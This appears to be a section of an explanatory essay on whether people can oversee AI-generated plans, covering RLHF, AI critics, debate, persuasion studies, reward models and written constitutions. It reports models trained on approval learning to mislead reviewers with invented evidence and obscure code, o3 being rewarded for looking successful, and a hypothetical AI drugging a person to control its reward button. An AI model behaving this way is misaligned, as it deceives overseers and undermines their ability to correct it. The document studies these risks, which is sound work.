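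### Answers trained to win approval

Nobody deliberately trained the AI in these studies to exploit the reviewers' weaknesses, but ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model may learn to give the kinds of wrong answers they approve.

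Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to read the code and run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model to get high scores from a program that predicted human ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate reviewers who run only a few simple ones. The table shows the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved before and after this training.

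| Task and training | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, trained on simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The reviewers were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so reviewers relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every one.

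Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, caused models to mislead people.

The models were small even for 2024, and the reviewers worked under short deadlines, so they might have caught more errors with more time. But OpenAI later found that graders had rewarded its o3 model for looking successful, which suggests that much more capable models can learn the same habit. A reviewer's past record may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will judge new plans. If developers have used last year's verdicts to train the planner, someone who caught 70 percent of bad plans last year could catch 50 percent this year while being just as careful.

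### Two papers that experts rejected

People can still recognize poor AI work when they know a subject very well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

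The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. The work looked substantial because the agents had run hundreds of experiments and written complete papers with long literature reviews, but the graders found serious faults. One agent, for instance, had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

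This is evidence that experts can avoid false approvals, but it doesn't measure false rejections, because neither paper was good. A grader who rejected everything an AI wrote would have given the same verdicts. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

Few reviewers will be as well prepared as these graders, who had spent months on exactly the question they were judging. Conference reviewers usually have a few hours and may know less about the topic. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. To match the original authors' expertise, a city would have to find someone who had already spent months working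 out how to clear its traffic. For a problem that no human has come close to solving, there may be no one with that expertise.

### Help from an AI critic

An AI critic might give less prepared reviewers some of what those authors knew. In Leike's example, a model points out a software bug. Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024) developed models that write such critiques. Wen and colleagues note that the 2022 work covered subtle, misleading errors but that most research on helping reviewers has not. Most of that research therefore provides little evidence about the errors that most worry supporters of plan approval.

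Recent evidence suggests that AI critics find problems people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When an AI reviewer made a criticism that no human reviewer had, it was correct 81.8 percent of the time.

The study also suggests how to choose critics. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for a human and an AI and 20.9 percent for two AIs. Adding one AI to a human panel therefore brings in mostly new points, but several AIs will repeat each other more. If three AI critics all overlook ambulances, the city may be more confident than it should be.

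Nearly one in five of the points the AI reviewers raised were wrong. If an AI reviewer raises eleven objections to a traffic plan and two are mistaken, a person who can't tell which two has to investigate all eleven. Someone without time for that may reject a good plan over a harm that wouldn't happen, or start ignoring the AI reviewer.

Critics can also bury the main problem among small ones. AI reviews of drafts by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied listed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but mixed the most damaging faults with numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. A human reviewer who wanted a plan to succeed could easily give too much weight to a favorable verdict as well.

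A person with an AI's help may still make a worse decision than the AI would alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The person may overrule the AI when it is right and defer to it when it is wrong. This doesn't clearly justify replacing the person in plan approval, because an AI that does better at a measurable task may still be worse at judging what people want.

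### Two AIs and a judge

A critic has no opponent to point out its mistaken objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the traffic example, one AI could attack the plan by pointing to the ambulance delay, and the other could defend it by disputing the estimate. The judge would then have to settle only that point instead of reading the whole plan.

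Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the experimenters assign it the wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024, which found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a reason to bring up.

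Later experiments had similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which still left them wrong more than 40 percent of the time. A single adviser again didn't help. The researchers say the benefit of debate carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their statistical test doesn't support that increase.

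Debate looks less impressive when compared with consulting an AI that can give whichever answer it judges correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people could question a leading model directly, and none of the more elaborate procedures gave better results overall. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such a procedure than by consulting a modern leading model.

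That comparison depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A person who accepts every answer scores 95 percent, while a skeptic who catches four of the five errors but wrongly rejects ten good answers scores 89 percent. Accepting every answer makes sense for homework, but the skeptic is much safer when the answers are plans that could be catastrophic, because they approve one bad plan instead of five. A consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't realistically describe today's models, but it is a better test of what happens when a system argues for something it shouldn't.

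Debate may also work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and others that used games to compare ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate did best when the gap in ability was fixed, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### An error that neither side can find

The judge in a debate may not be able to follow the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's reasoning can be short in a form that another AI can judge, but far too long to write out in steps a person could check. One response is to let the debaters lead the judge to a single step:

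1. The first debater, A, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The second debater, B, challenges the claim that looks false.
3. A divides that claim into smaller ones, and B challenges one of those.
4. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check.

With 100 claims in each round, three rounds are enough to pick out one detail from a million. If A's answer is wrong, at least one first-round claim must be false, and a false claim must depend on another false one. An honest B who can find the false claim each time will lead the judge to a mistake the judge can see.

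Debate breaks down when one debater can't find the flaw in the other's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no solution to them.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. B can run a quick test proving that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. B therefore knows that A is wrong but can only guess which range to challenge. The chance of guessing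 correctly is 1 in 100 in the first round, and 1 in a million over three rounds.

In this case, B could show the judge the test. That isn't possible when B's reason for doubting A is also too complicated for a person to follow. Trusting A would then lead the judge to approve some flawed arguments, but if the judge sided with B whenever B said there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest B could get good arguments rejected.

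*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer by giving B an easier job:

1. A, now called the prover, divides the argument into smaller claims as before.
2. B, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to identify the false one.
3. A picks a claim whose probability B has misjudged and says whether it should be higher or lower.
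4. They repeat the process on that claim, and A scores by exposing errors in B's probabilities.

In the example, B believes that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor, so B can say that each range is 99 percent likely to contain none. To expose a large error, A would have to point to the range that contains the factor, but A can't find it either. A could pick another range, where the correct probability is 100 percent, but B's estimate is off by only one percentage point there, so A gains little. A dishonest debater can no longer win merely by hiding an error that neither side can find.

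The guarantee holds only if an honest prover has an argument that still works when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 necessary steps. If B gives each step a 99 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. B has then cast doubt on a sound argument without finding anything wrong with it. So the method protects better against false approvals than against false rejections, which is acceptable when rejecting a plan is safe. The guarantee is also a mathematical result about idealized debaters, and a real judge could still get the last simple claim wrong.

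### When the AI is the better talker

In most everyday use, a person hears from one AI, with no opponent to argue against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such conversations can change people's minds. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

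The AI systems shifted people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Across the first two studies, 48 percent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a later study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

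Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. An office that reviews plans could set similar limits on an AI that answers its questions. But the AI might still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and a 50-word limit would make it easier for the AI to leave something out.

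These experiments measured changes of opinion, which aren't necessarily mistakes. People should change their minds when they hear a good argument, and policy questions have no agreed answers to check opinions against. The increase in false approvals that Wen and colleagues found is more direct evidence that AI can mislead reviewers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a capable AI can change people's opinions substantially in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so a reviewer who feels convinced after talking to the planner has learned less about the plan than they may think.

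### Judging without an answer key

Researchers can count false approvals only if they know which answers are wrong, so they mostly use tasks with a known solution, such as a question about a passage, a program that must pass tests or a claim about a disease. Even for the errands, experts had written correct plans in advance.

A reviewer could do well on all these tasks and still be bad at judging plans that have no known right answer. To judge such a plan, the reviewer may have to ask who would be worse off if it worked, predict how they will feel about the result in ten years, or weigh faster journeys against ambulances arriving later, none of which is needed to decide whether a program works. Developers reject 39 percent of plans, and some of those rejections probably involve judgments of this kind, but no one has checked which rejections or approvals the developers later regretted.

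Researchers could use old plans to test how well people predict outcomes. A city's archives might contain dozens of traffic schemes from fifteen years ago, each with the description that officials read at the time. Reviewers who didn't know what had happened could approve or reject each scheme, alone or with help from a critic or a debate. For the schemes that the city carried out, the researchers could compare these verdicts with accident records, ambulance times and the opinions of current residents. They could then count how often reviewers approved schemes that turned out badly or rejected schemes that turned out well. But human planners wrote all the schemes, so the test wouldn't include the strange plans that an AI might find.

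## Can an AI learn people's standards from their judgments?

People who review hundreds of traffic plans for a city may be unable to write down what makes a plan acceptable, but a program might learn this from the plans they accepted and rejected. Such a program is called a reward model. Developers train it on people's judgments until it can predict how those people would score new cases. The city could then use the model, in place of a written specification, to score a million plans overnight.

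### From choices to scores

Researchers often show people two outcomes and ask which is better, because people compare more consistently than they give scores. To turn the choices into scores, they usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each outcome has a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

*P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).*

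Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, which rises toward 100 percent as A's lead grows. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. This is much like Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

Suppose 100 people compare three traffic plans. Seventy-five prefer A to B, which is odds of 3 to 1, so A's score must exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. Eighty prefer B to C, which is odds of 4 to 1, so B's score must exceed C's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If C's score is 0, B's is about 1.39 and A's is about 2.48. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts odds of 12 to 1, so about 92 people in 100 should prefer A.

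That prediction would be wrong if people noticed only when comparing A with C that A closes the road to a school, and then split evenly between the two. No set of scores would then fit all three results, because the formula puts every outcome on a single scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, so they did not behave as if they had a single scale.

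Scores for three plans also give no information about a fourth. Researchers therefore train a neural network that takes in an outcome, such as a video or a written plan, and produces a score. They adjust the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave that choice. A choice given a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11, and one given 10 percent adds 2.30.

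Careless answers can hide how bad an outcome is. Suppose people choose between an ordinary plan and one that would kill thousands, and five in 100 click the wrong button. Under the formula, this gives odds of 19 to 1 and a gap of 2.94, not much more than the gap between A and C. If the researchers instead assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, they should expect five wrong clicks even if the gap is unlimited. The same 100 choices therefore fit a fairly strong preference or an unlimited one, depending on what the researchers assume about mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), which describes tests for such methods, warns that the formula can misjudge people's preferences when nobody knows how irrational or biased they are.

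### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The best-known early demonstration is now almost a decade old. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Three things happened at once in their experiments:

1. The system practiced a task and adjusted its behavior to earn higher scores from the reward model.
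2. People watched pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip.
3. The reward model updated its scores to fit all the choices so far.

One task was to make a simulated robot called Hopper do backflips. It isn't obvious how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but anyone can see whether a robot has done one. After the researchers themselves made 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. For most of the standard robot tasks, they hired contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and usually answered in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' official scoring rules.

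On one of these tasks, training on people's choices worked clearly better than training on the same number of choices generated from the official rule. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The official rule also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

People's judgments worked less well in video games. They often trained the system only about as well as a set of error-free judgments 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and supplied judgments at an uneven rate. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge.

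The reward model also needed new judgments as the system's behavior changed. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what makes for good play from the early clips.

A backflip is an easy case for recognition because a two-second clip shows everything that matters, and a simulated robot that lands on its head does no damage. Someone comparing two-second clips of the city's traffic would learn almost nothing about whether ambulances reach the hospital in time.

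### Judging behavior before it happens

The robot had to fall over before anyone could object to falling. That won't do for a plan that could kill people, so later researchers tried to collect the judgments first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method that invents possible behavior, asks a user to label it good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels before the system acts. The method looks for four kinds of behavior:

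- behavior that several copies of the reward model score differently;
- behavior that the reward model scores very highly, in case it is wrong;
- behavior that it scores very low, to confirm that it has understood what is unsafe;
- behavior unlike anything the user has labeled.

In one test, a system had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It trained from the lower left, where it rarely came near the trap, and then had to start from the upper right. The first labels marked places in the lower left as neutral and the goal, farther up and to the right, as good. The reward model wrongly gave even higher scores to places beyond the goal in that direction. When the method searched for the highest-scoring behavior, it proposed places in the upper right corner, and the user labeled them neutral. The finished reward model recognized every unsafe place, and the system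 never entered the trap. Systems that could get labels only for places they had visited failed 75 percent of the time.

In these tests, a program that always gave the right answer stood in for the user. The experiments therefore show that the method finds useful questions, but they don't show that people can answer them. When the method searched aggressively for informative behavior in a car-racing game, it produced sequences that a person would have struggled to interpret. Reddy and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to judge how well a system runs something as complicated as public transit.

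In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had a system collect apples in a simulated arena, sometimes with no walls to stop it from falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring, and the researchers used the recordings to train a program to predict what the system would see after each action. Contractors then spent ten hours watching predicted videos and drawing a curve under each one to show how well things were going at every moment. In the arena without walls, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard method. Most of the remaining falls happened when the contractors themselves went over the edge while exploring.

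Rahtz and colleagues say they assumed only that a person can recognize when behavior is unsafe or heading that way. But they also told the contractors to draw a rising curve as the system approached an apple and negative values near the edge, so the contractors were applying a standard the researchers had already put into words. A system that maximized this standard would walk up to an apple and stand there, so the researchers had to add a written rule that rewarded it for eating the apple. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn a simple standard from people's judgments, but it doesn't show that a program can learn a standard nobody can state.

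### Predicting the answer without asking

Even if a system asks all its questions beforehand, it may have too many for people to answer. Paul Christiano discussed this problem with Yudkowsky around 2016, under Arbital's entry on Task AGI. He expected that consulting people about every important decision would become impractical. People would need AI systems to help them answer, and those systems would have questions of their own, so the demand for human attention could grow exponentially.

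Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie," a modified version of a system that behaves safely when it consults a person. The modified system consults the person only occasionally, at random. The rest of the time, it predicts what they would say and acts as if they had said it. He claimed that the modified system would cause a catastrophe only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original system would have caused one too.

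Christiano didn't think the predictions had to be perfect. He expected most errors to lead the system to do something slightly different from what the person wanted, as any misunderstanding might. The predictions where an error would be dangerous seemed easy to get right, because it takes no subtle knowledge of human values to predict that someone won't order their own death. He also thought a program could learn to identify most instructions that a person would have even a 1 percent chance of strongly opposing. He set aside one exception, in which the system believes it is in a simulation where something hostile is about to replace the person.

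Yudkowsky mostly accepted the claim about the pseudo-genie but doubted that the predictions would be accurate when it mattered most. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person finds this mistake absurd, but the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence. Similarly, reviewers might approve nine plans for reasons the AI never detected, then find that the tenth lacks what made the others acceptable.

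Random consultations probably wouldn't reveal such a mistake in time. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions, consults a person on 100 of them, chosen at random, and predicts the person's judgment wrongly once in 1,000 decisions. There is about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that all 100 consultations confirm its predictions, even though it will make about ten mistakes. A perfect record in the consultations therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophic mistake among the other decisions.

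Yudkowsky also worried about objections that are unlikely on any one occasion but likely in the long run. Suppose a person has a 5 percent chance of raising a vital objection in each round of instructions. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict no objection every time, and it will be right in 95 percent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, a real person would almost certainly object at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 99.4 percent), but the system would never predict an objection. Designers could reduce this problem by having the system simulate an objection in 5 percent of rounds, or stop whenever the chance of one is above 1 percent. Both fixes require the system to know that the chance is 5 percent and not zero.

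He preferred a system that avoids unnecessary effects of every kind and tells people about the large ones it still expects. It would report many harmless effects and avoid others for no reason, but it wouldn't need to predict which ones people consider harmful. Christiano doubted that this was any easier, because he didn't see how to define harm for a system without relying on predictions of what the user would call harm.

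Even perfect predictions of people's judgments wouldn't have reassured Yudkowsky, because he feared that a search could find something extreme that people really would approve by mistake. Armstrong's siren worlds, described in the first section, are an example.

### Have language models closed the gap?

Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote before anyone could describe a plan to a computer in English and get a sensible opinion of it. A present-day language model would immediately rate rescuing someone's mother by blowing up the building she is in as a bad plan. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values.

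According to Barnett, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, used to say that it would be hard to write an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and also hard to get an AI to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that writing the function was easier than they had expected. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He predicted that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function."

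Barnett distinguishes this from understanding what people value. An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing, which would not help a designer. But anyone could get GPT-4's judgments by asking. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI not to understand them.

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had claimed the latter. He rejects that reading in a May 2024 note at the top of his essay on wishes, and adds that the story's central example isn't about an AI. When Barnett pressed him, Yudkowsky replied that alignment would still be too hard even with a perfect judge of outcomes, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. He also denied that anyone could connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist physically, for example as a person pressing a button. An AI that wants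 the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to take control of the button.

Barnett was more optimistic that people could stay in control of the supervision. He argued that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that people could evaluate and monitor a system with the help of AI tools that have no goals of their own. His optimism depends partly on the first claim, which is disputed.

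Others took a middle position. One participant thought machines could now easily compute very complicated functions, including descriptions of human values that would have seemed like "impossible magic" in 2007. On this view, the remaining difficulty is making such a function the AI's own values. A later reviewer of Barnett's post agreed that opinions had changed since 2007, when people thought it would be impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a convenient form. Barnett conceded a year later that he had worded the post carelessly, but he stood by its content.

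Barnett seems right that language models weaken the first premise of plan approval, that people can't write the standard in advance. People still can't write it, but they can now consult a model that applies much of it. If the user of the Outcome Pump could have had a language model review each proposed future, the model would have rejected the gas explosion and the fall from the window without needing a rule against either.

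How much this helps depends on how the designers use the answers. A language model could screen a few plans before a person sees them, or a planner could search for the plan that the model rates highest. The search would have the same weakness as a search under a written rule, because it could pick out the few plans that the model badly overrates. Sensible answers to the questions people normally ask are good evidence that the model can screen plans, but much weaker evidence that it can guide a search. Even a model that matches an ordinary person's judgment would approve the traffic plan if the description left out the ambulance delay, for the same reason the person did.

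### Standards in ordinary language

Developers already combine learned judgment with written standards. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, first published in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the models struggled to apply the earlier version to situations it didn't cover. The burning building example shows the same problem with specifications on a larger scale.

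Anthropic responded by explaining more. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for its models' values and behavior. Its listed authors include Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal for tool AI began the debate in the first section, and several Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from a simple list. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives the document's length as more than 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Anthropic thinks that giving its reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training, but it warns that the models' answers might not always live up to the document.

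Some fixed rules remain, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training examples and to rank answers. Ranking produces the same kind of comparison that contractors made between video clips in 2017, but with a written standard to refer to.

A constitution like this is a specification in that its writers wrote it before seeing the cases. It differs from the wishes in Yudkowsky's essay because the model reading it can fill in what the writers left out. The Outcome Pump couldn't interpret an instruction to avoid serious harm, but a language model can draw on the many descriptions of harm in its training data. The writers can therefore leave much of their tacit knowledge unstated, as they would in a letter to a colleague. But they can't tell from the text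 how the model will interpret it in an unfamiliar case. To find out, they have to look at the model's answers and recognize the bad ones.

Another approach is to write a separate standard for each case. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle health questions, contains 5,000 conversations and scoring rubrics written by 262 physicians. If someone describes sudden chest pain, for example, a rubric might award points for telling them to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting that they wait until morning. A language model checks each answer against the rubric. The physician only has to foresee what would make an answer to one question good or bad, which is easier than writing a general rule for every medical question, but someone has to write a new rubric for each conversation.

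OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but agreement isn't the same as accuracy. If two graders are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, they will agree 82 percent of the time, when both are right (0.9²) or both are wrong (0.1²). A grader that copied all the mistakes of a physician who is right 90 percent of the time would always agree with that physician but be no more accurate. The grader was also given the physicians' criteria, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have produced them itself.

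### What a program learns from its judges

Collecting more judgments can cancel out reviewers' independent mistakes, but not mistakes that most of them share. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the ambulance delay, independently of the rest. Among 101 reviewers, a majority will almost certainly notice it, and a reward model trained on their verdicts can learn that such delays are bad. But if the description says "response intervals will lengthen" and 60 percent of readers skim past it, most verdicts will be approvals. Training on 10,000 of them will only strengthen the reward model's prediction that people don't mind the delay. Developers who then train a planner to score well on the reward model may get more plans with sentences that readers skim past, just as the models that Wen and colleagues trained on approval became better at getting wrong answers accepted.

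Scores learned from people's judgments can hide disagreements. If 60 residents prefer plan A and 40 prefer plan B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. It could give the same result if all 100 residents leaned only slightly toward A, or if 60 wanted a shorter commute and the other 40 lived in the district that A cuts off from the hospital. A planner that picks the plan with the higher score would choose A in both cases. Training a separate reward model for each district would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide how much each district's objections count.

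Shankar and colleagues observed that people's criteria can also change while they are judging. A reward model trained on a month of judgments may therefore mix people's earlier and later standards and match neither.

The hardest cases are those unlike anything the judges have seen. A reward model scores these too, and the score looks no different from one based on thousands of similar judgments. Developers can train several reward models and send a plan to a person when their scores differ widely. Christiano and colleagues used such disagreement to choose which clips to show people, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. Models trained on the same judgments can also make the same mistake, and their scores would then agree despite being wrong.

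Sending the plan to a person doesn't guarantee a better answer, because they may not have a settled view either. In the 2017 experiments, people could say that they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers left those answers out of the training data. That made sense for backflips, but a city training a program to judge traffic plans would do better to keep such answers, so that the program could learn to predict when people will be unsure. It would still learn this only from the kinds of plans that had already made someone hesitate.
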